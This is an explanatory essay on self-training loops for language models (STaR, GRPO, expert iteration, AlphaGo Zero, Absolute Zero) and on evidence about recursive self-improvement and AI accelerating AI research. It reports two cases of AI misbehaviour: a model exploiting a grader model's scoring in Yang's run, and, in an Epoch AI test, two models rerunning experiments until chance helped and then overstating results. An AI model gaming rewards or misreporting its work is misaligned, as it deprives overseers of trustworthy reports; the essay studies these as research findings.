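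The difference came mainly from how the two methods treat bad steps. A solution can reach the right letter despite an invalid step, and fine-tuning imitates the whole solution, including the mistake. GRPO instead makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. The fine-tuned model tried many shortcuts, but most were invalid.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They tested it on four levels of circuits that were too long to simplify step by step within the token limit, with 40 circuits at each level. The trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 circuits at the four levels within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. The trained model also used a shortcut that training had never shown or required, correctly in 7 of 9 circuits.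 This is good evidence that it learned something that carries over to new problems. But the token limit is what made these problems hard, and with a higher limit the original models might have solved many of them one step at a time.

The kind of task may matter too. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a set of documents. They made 64 attempts at each of 100 questions of two kinds. On each kind, the trained model gained five questions and lost one. On mathematics, which it was not trained on, it gained three and lost three. Ten gains against two losses on the search questions is suggestive, but a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

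### Finishing, reliability and reach

Published scores usually come from a single attempt under a token limit, so a model can improve just by finishing more often. If $f$ is the share of attempts that finish and $a$ is the share of those that are correct, accuracy is $fa$. Writing $f'$ and $a'$ for the values after training, the change is

$$f'a' - fa = (f' - f)\,a' + f\,(a' - a)$$

The first term is the gain from finishing more attempts, and the second is the gain from getting more of the finished answers right. If a model goes from finishing 60% of its attempts to finishing 90%, and 80% of its finished answers are correct both times, its accuracy rises from 48% to 72% even though it doesn't reason any better.

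*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) applied this split to 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, comparing each with the model it was trained from. It added a third part, reach, which is the trained model's score on problems the original couldn't solve, minus the original's score on problems the trained model couldn't solve. A model counts as unable to solve a problem if it finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong.

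With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing answers within the limit accounted for 82% of the change. Sixteen of the models had been trained with enough tokens for the original to finish nearly every time, and in all sixteen, better reliability was part of the gain on physics problems. Reach added at most 2.1 points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved. The original model solved most of them when given more attempts, and only five held up as problems that only the trained model could solve.

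These results conflict less than they appear to, because the studies define reach differently. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts, while Yang allowed eight and started from models that distillation had already improved. If the original model never solved a problem but left some attempts unfinished, Yang counted that problem as a matter of finishing or reliability. These problems made up a tenth to a third of the gain. Many of the puzzles that Abdulsalam and colleagues counted as new would probably fall into this group. All of these models are small by current standards, so the results may not hold for the largest ones.

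### How much of the apparent gain is noise?

The most direct test of STaR itself is *Phantom Gains*, by Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds with several methods and had the model attempt each test problem 128 times. They also tested the untrained model repeatedly, as if it had been trained. In one comparison, it appeared to have learned to solve 7 of the 25 AIME competition problems it had not solved before, although it had not changed.

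To get a more reliable baseline, they pooled 11 tests of the untrained model, giving 1,408 attempts per problem. They then used a statistical test to decide which problems the model had really become better at solving.

| Training | Unsolved problems that appeared newly solved | Rarely solved problems that really improved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% on average | 0 of 22 |
| STaR | 32% | 0–2 of 22 |
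| Fine-tuning on majority-vote answers | 17–36% | 0–2 of 22 |
| Distillation from a stronger model | 55–67% | 8–11 of 22 |

STaR's 32% is well above the untrained model's average but within the range of 0% to 36% found in individual comparisons of the untrained model with itself. The last column covers problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, including ten that it never solved. The comparison on those ten was inconclusive. The result therefore shows that distillation helps much more than self-training on very hard problems, but not that self-training can never teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. The run was also fairly short, at three rounds of 256 problems.

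### Why more rounds stop helping

The simplest reason is that the model masters the easy problems and then has little left to learn from them. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the share of training problems the model got right in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16.0% to 64.3%, so most of the later training went into problems it had already nearly mastered. On new problems, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. ReST-EM's gains on new problems also came mostly in the first round.

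Pass@256 drops because the model's solutions become less varied. Perfect training would keep the 75-to-25 ratio between the two methods in the first example. But with only eight attempts, a method the model uses 2% of the time has an 85% chance of not appearing. Training then reinforces the more common method and makes the rare one rarer. As a result, the model may no longer solve problems that only the rare method can solve.

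In one response, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts failed. GRPO learns nothing from these problems, but they gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, which makes the failed solutions less likely and others more likely. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two harder benchmarks.

Another response is to bring in outside help. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a teacher model to write solutions to 20 problems near the edge of a model's ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, average pass@256 across five models was 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary RLVR left it 0.5 points below. A few good examples seem to be enough for a model to start learning from problems that otherwise give no signal.

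More training can also make a model worse. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, Lin (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on programming problems using REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, and rewarded the model when its programs passed their tests. Accuracy rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. That was a single run, but shorter runs with several random seeds and two model sizes showed the same rise and fall. Lin suggests that the model came to rely on a narrow set of brittle patterns that had earned rewards early on.

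Switching to GRPO gave better final results on the 7-billion-parameter model, but accuracy still fell about 17 points from its peak within each short run. STaR may be less prone to this kind of collapse because it restarts training from the base model each round, so damage to the parameters can't build up, although flawed training data can still carry over.

Models can also learn to exploit the checker. In one of Yang's training runs, a second model awarded points for describing the physics of a problem correctly. The model in training learned to exploit the scoring, so he could no longer measure whether its physics had improved.

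Repeated training on model output tends to make a model worse if nothing checks the output. Suppose a phrase appears in one passage out of 1,000. A sample of 1,000 passages has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample that misses it may never produce it. Over many generations, more of the rare material disappears. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), and demonstrated it by training each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one.

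Two replies suggest ways to prevent model collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse if each generation's text was added to the human data instead of replacing it. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2024) found that selecting good synthetic examples can also prevent collapse, even with an imperfect checker. STaR has some of both protections because it filters its data and restarts training from a base model trained on human text.

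### When the model is its own checker

Without an outside checker, the loop can only improve a model that is better at recognizing correct answers than at producing them. Suppose a fraction $p$ of its answers are correct, and its own check accepts a fraction $a$ of the correct ones and $b$ of the wrong ones. Among the answers it accepts, the share that are correct is

$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)\,b}$$

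The difference $p' - p$ is one way to measure the generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at checking answers than at producing them. If 40% of the answers are correct, and the check accepts 90% of those and 30% of the wrong ones, then 67% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 27 points. If the check accepts right and wrong answers equally often, the gap is zero and filtering doesn't change the share of correct answers. With a perfect answer key, $b$ is zero and every accepted answer is correct.

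Suppose the model learns to reproduce its accepted answers exactly, but its judgement stays the same. In the next round it accepts everything it writes, so its accuracy stays at 67%. To improve further, it also has to get better at judging its answers.

A model can learn this way to solve problems it could not solve before, at least for a while. When Huang and colleagues trained PaLM on its own majority-vote answers, both its single answers and its majority votes became more accurate, and the votes were still more accurate than the single answers after one round.

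How much easier it is to check an answer than to find one depends on the task. A model can check the solution to an equation by substituting it back in, which is often much easier than solving the equation. But if the model has learned the wrong date for a historical event, it will probably accept that date when it checks its answer, and training on the answer will make the error more frequent.

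## Does it show that AI can improve itself without limit, or without new human data?

STaR alone shows neither. The questions, answer key and training procedure stay the same however many times researchers run the loop, and the gains usually shrink after a few rounds. Both claims rest on stronger versions of the loop. The best evidence for them comes from the board game Go, where a similar loop produced a program far better than any human player.

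The STaR paper presented the method as a way for a model to improve itself, but the idea reached a wider public through news about OpenAI. In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name 'Strawberry'* quoted an unnamed source who saw similarities between Strawberry and STaR. Noah Goodman, who co-wrote the STaR paper, told Reuters that STaR could in theory take language models beyond human-level intelligence, which he called "both exciting and terrifying". Goodman had no connection with OpenAI and did not know how Strawberry worked, so his remark concerns only what STaR might do.

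OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, that September and announced a stronger one, o3, in December. By January 2025 some observers were arguing that the main value of a model like o1 was to produce training data for the next one. Such a model may make many failed attempts before it solves a hard problem. The developer can then remove the failed attempts and train the successor on the shortened solution, so that it solves similar problems quickly and has more time for harder ones. On this view, a company might even keep its best model private and use the computing power for more training. These observers cautioned that unless the skills carried over to very different tasks, the training might raise benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its usual pace.

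### Amplify, distil, repeat

The philosopher Toby Ord made the fullest version of the argument in a Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A developer first amplifies a model by letting it think for much longer about each problem. The developer then trains a new model to produce the same results with less thinking, which Ord calls distillation. The process then repeats with the new model. This is expert iteration with a language model in place of the game-playing network.

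His main example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind built in 2017 without using any human games. Like the Hex program, it used expert iteration, but its network also learned to predict who would win. In each round, two copies of the network played 25,000 games against each other. Each copy guided a tree search that called it thousands of times.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to none. It levelled off after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer meaningfully improve at predicting the search's moves.

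| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

In the Elo system, a player rated $d$ points higher should win with odds of $10^{d/400}$ to 1. The full system was rated 2,130 points above its own network, which implies odds of about 200,000 to 1, so the search helped a great deal even at the end. But the network alone played at roughly professional level without looking ahead.

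Ord thinks the same process could plausibly produce much more powerful language models quickly, but he doesn't claim to know that it would work. It might level off early, need a much larger model in each round, or take years of engineering.

### Does the argument carry over from Go?

Longer thinking helps language models. In OpenAI's charts, o1's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from roughly 20% to 80% when it used about 100 times more computing power per answer. Longer thinking helps most with problems that take people a long time and problems whose solutions can be checked. But with many techniques for longer thinking, performance reaches a limit that more computing power can't raise, although developers were raising that limit quickly when Ord wrote.

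Training can capture part of the benefit. After training, for example, PaLM scored nearly as well with one attempt as it previously had by voting over 32. But a network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't learn everything that a long search finds. AlphaGo Zero's network never played nearly as well alone as it did with search. Language models have an advantage here because they can learn to write a shorter and better rationale before answering.

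It is less clear that each round prepares the way for the next. Suppose the first round adds $g$ points to some measure of ability, and each later round adds $r$ times as much as the one before. After $n$ rounds the total gain is

$$G_n = g\,\frac{1 - r^n}{1 - r}$$

If $g$ is 10 and $r$ is 0.5, the model improves in every round but never gains more than 20 points in total. It can improve without limit only if $r$ is at least 1. ReST-EM's gains on new problems shrank, with $r$ well below 1.

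Go keeps $r$ high for longer because the opponent improves along with the player. Each round brings new and harder positions, and the rules always determine who won. A model learns less and less from a fixed list of questions. Even AlphaGo Zero reached a plateau, but that plateau was far above the human level, so we can't assume that a loop's limit is low enough to be reassuring just because it has one.

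Some tasks also can't be checked automatically. A program can test code or compare a number with an answer key, but it can't determine whether an essay is insightful. Ord suggests that a model could write many essays, edit them over several rounds and keep those it rates as most original and least prone to error. The judge would then be another model, and training would favour whatever that model rates highly. Reasoning learned in mathematics might instead carry over to other subjects, but the evidence in small models is mixed. For example, the document-search model that Zhai and colleagues trained showed no overall gain in mathematics.

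The loop may also become too expensive to continue before it runs out of things to learn. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 suggest that raising AIME scores from 26% to 88% took about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, while about 100 times more thinking per answer gives a similar gain. Reinforcement learning needs so much compute partly because a checker returns only a pass or fail for an answer that may be thousands of tokens long. That result carries at most one bit of information, and only 0.08 bits on average if 1% of answers pass. Pre-training, by contrast, gives the model something to learn from at every token.

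Reinforcement learning was still a bargain at first, because developers had spent so little on it. If it uses a fraction $f$ of the computing power spent on pre-training, then using ten times more multiplies the total training cost by

$$\frac{1 + 10f}{1 + f}$$

The total rises by only 9% at $f = 0.01$, but becomes 5.5 times larger at $f = 1$. A chart xAI showed when it launched Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested the company had already reached $f = 1$.

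One reply is that a model doesn't have to reason at length every time a user asks a question. The developer can run the long reasoning once, filter the results and train the next model on them, as in the argument about o1. It is hard to tell from public comparisons how much of the benefit the next model keeps, because successive models also differ in their pre-training and in how developers test them. The charts also reflect the training methods of 2024 and 2025. Better methods would reduce the compute needed for each gain, and AI systems might help to invent them.

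### Improving the model or improving the method

By recursive self-improvement, most people mean that AI improves the methods for building AI, so each gain helps to produce the next. STaR has a weak form of this feedback, because a better model writes better rationales for the next round. Ord says that amplification and distillation would arguably count as recursive self-improvement for a similar reason. But 16 rounds of STaR improve a model's addition without making it any better at designing training methods.

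In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues tried to improve the code that calls a language model instead of the model itself. They started with a short program, the improver, that asks a language model for several better versions of a piece of code and returns the one with the highest score. They then ran the improver on its own code, scoring each new version by how well it improved other programs. With GPT-4, the improver got better over several rounds and adopted strategies such as genetic algorithms, which combine and mutate promising solutions. It got worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The researchers did not call this full recursive self-improvement because the language model never changed.

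| System | Model | Procedure | Problems | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | improves | fixed | fixed | answer key |
| AlphaGo Zero | improves | fixed | new positions from self-play | rules of Go |
| Self-Taught Optimizer | fixed | improves | fixed | score on test tasks |

Combining these would bring a system closer to recursive self-improvement, but progress would accelerate only if the gains were large enough. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) lists three conditions for an explosive loop: models must be able to keep improving themselves, each improvement must lead to a bigger one, and friction must not build up. The second condition means that $r$ is greater than 1 in the formula above. Lambert expects $r$ to be closer to 1, with AI central to AI development but progress roughly linear.

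Lambert's first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. An agent can run experiments nonstop to improve a single score, but a higher score doesn't always mean a more useful model. The best researchers make many ideas work together. Lambert thinks more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, especially in gaining it without damaging other abilities. He also expects extra agents and computing power to bring more repetition and waste.

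### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Since Lambert wrote that in March 2026, the case for acceleration has become stronger. In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check these estimates. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

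This estimate was the biggest reason the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of that happening by November below 4%. They now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

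Their forecast depends less on an accelerating loop than it may seem, because their linear projection also reaches this point by the end of 2027 if progress continues at its recent pace. So Lambert could be right that progress is linear but wrong to find that reassuring. But the projection holds only if the recent pace is real and lasts. It also relies on measuring researchers' "taste", their skill at choosing experiments, which is much harder to score than a mathematics answer.

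Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole, although AI was automating parts of it. In November, however, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. It also reports that AI writes over 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still need repeated human guidance or contributions.

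AI can write most of a lab's code without speeding up its research very much. Suppose coding takes up a share $s$ of the work and AI makes it $k$ times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1 - s) + s/k}$$

If coding is 20% of the work and becomes ten times faster, the project becomes 1.22 times as fast. Even instant coding would only make it 1.25 times as fast. Making it 1.7 times as fast would require AI to help with much more than coding, such as choosing experiments and interpreting the results.

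The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could do this kind of work from start to finish (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave two models 3,000 hours of GPU time each and asked them to invent a better training technique. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a relative of STaR in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Humans had invented it recently, and neither model had seen it.

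GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, then overstated the results in their write-ups, and people had to check the work to discover this. Selecting the best of many similar runs favors lucky ones, just as STaR's filter keeps lucky guesses.

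Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still did not fully match it, so having the idea was only part of the difficulty. The test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye add that models from a year ago would have scored far worse than recent ones. The result doesn't contradict METR's estimate, since AI that can't run a research project alone may still make human researchers much faster.

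### How much human text is left?

The other argument starts from the data wall, the predicted point at which the supply of useful human-written text limits further training. In *Will We Run Out of Data?* (2024), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the usable stock of public human text is about 300 trillion tokens, and plausibly between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use it all up sometime between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate.

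That period has now begun, but it is hard to say how close developers are to running out of text. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens in 2025, roughly an eighth of the central estimate, including some text written by earlier models. Leading American companies mostly keep their figures private. Good text may also run out long before text in general. Ord notes that the indexed web held about 30 times as many unused tokens as a GPT-4-level model needs, yet court documents show that Meta's staff called a library of pirated books essential for matching the best models.

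STaR saves people from writing most of the rationales, but it still needs other human data. For CommonsenseQA, people had to supply 9,741 training questions with correct answers, and GPT-J had already learned from about 400 billion tokens of mostly human text. The loop made better use of what the model had learned from that text, but the results don't show that a model could do without it.

Synthetic data can still delay the point at which developers run out of training data. Where a checker exists, a developer can have a reasoning model write huge numbers of proofs and programs, keep the good ones and add them to the next model's pre-training data. Ord also suggests using models to grade human documents, which could make some unused web text worth training on. Both approaches still need a reliable way to tell good text from bad.

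### Models that write their own problems

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed the human questions and answers too. One model both proposes and solves programming problems. It may have to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs the code to check that each problem is valid and each solution is correct.

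To stop the model from writing trivial or impossible problems, the researchers reward it according to how often it can solve them. If it solves a problem in a share $s$ of its attempts, the reward for proposing the problem is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 - s & \text{if } 0 < s < 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } s = 0 \text{ or } s = 1 \end{cases}$$

With eight attempts, a problem solved once earns a reward of 0.875, and one solved seven times earns 0.125. A problem that is solved every time, or not at all, earns nothing. As the model improves, it has to find harder problems to earn the same reward, much as AlphaGo Zero faced a stronger opponent in each round.

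A 7-billion-parameter coding model trained this way rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on average across programming benchmarks, and from 23.9% to 39.1% in mathematics. The model had practised only on code, so the mathematics gain shows that skills transferred between two fields with checkable answers. It doesn't show that they would transfer to fields without such answers. The model had already learned from trillions of tokens of text and code before it wrote its first problem.

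Absolute Zero uses Python to check answers, much as the rules of Go determine who won a game. *R-Zero* (2025) has no such external check. One copy of a model writes mathematics problems, another tries each problem several times, and its most common answer is treated as correct. This raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average mathematics score by 6.5 points. But as the problems became harder, the share of these majority answers that were correct fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

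*SPICE* (2025) checks answers against human writing. The model that sets the problems reads a document from a large collection and bases both the question and the answer on it. The model that solves them cannot see the document. This method works in subjects where no program could verify an answer, and scores rose by about 9 points in mathematics and 10 in general reasoning. However, the loop again depends on a supply of human documents.
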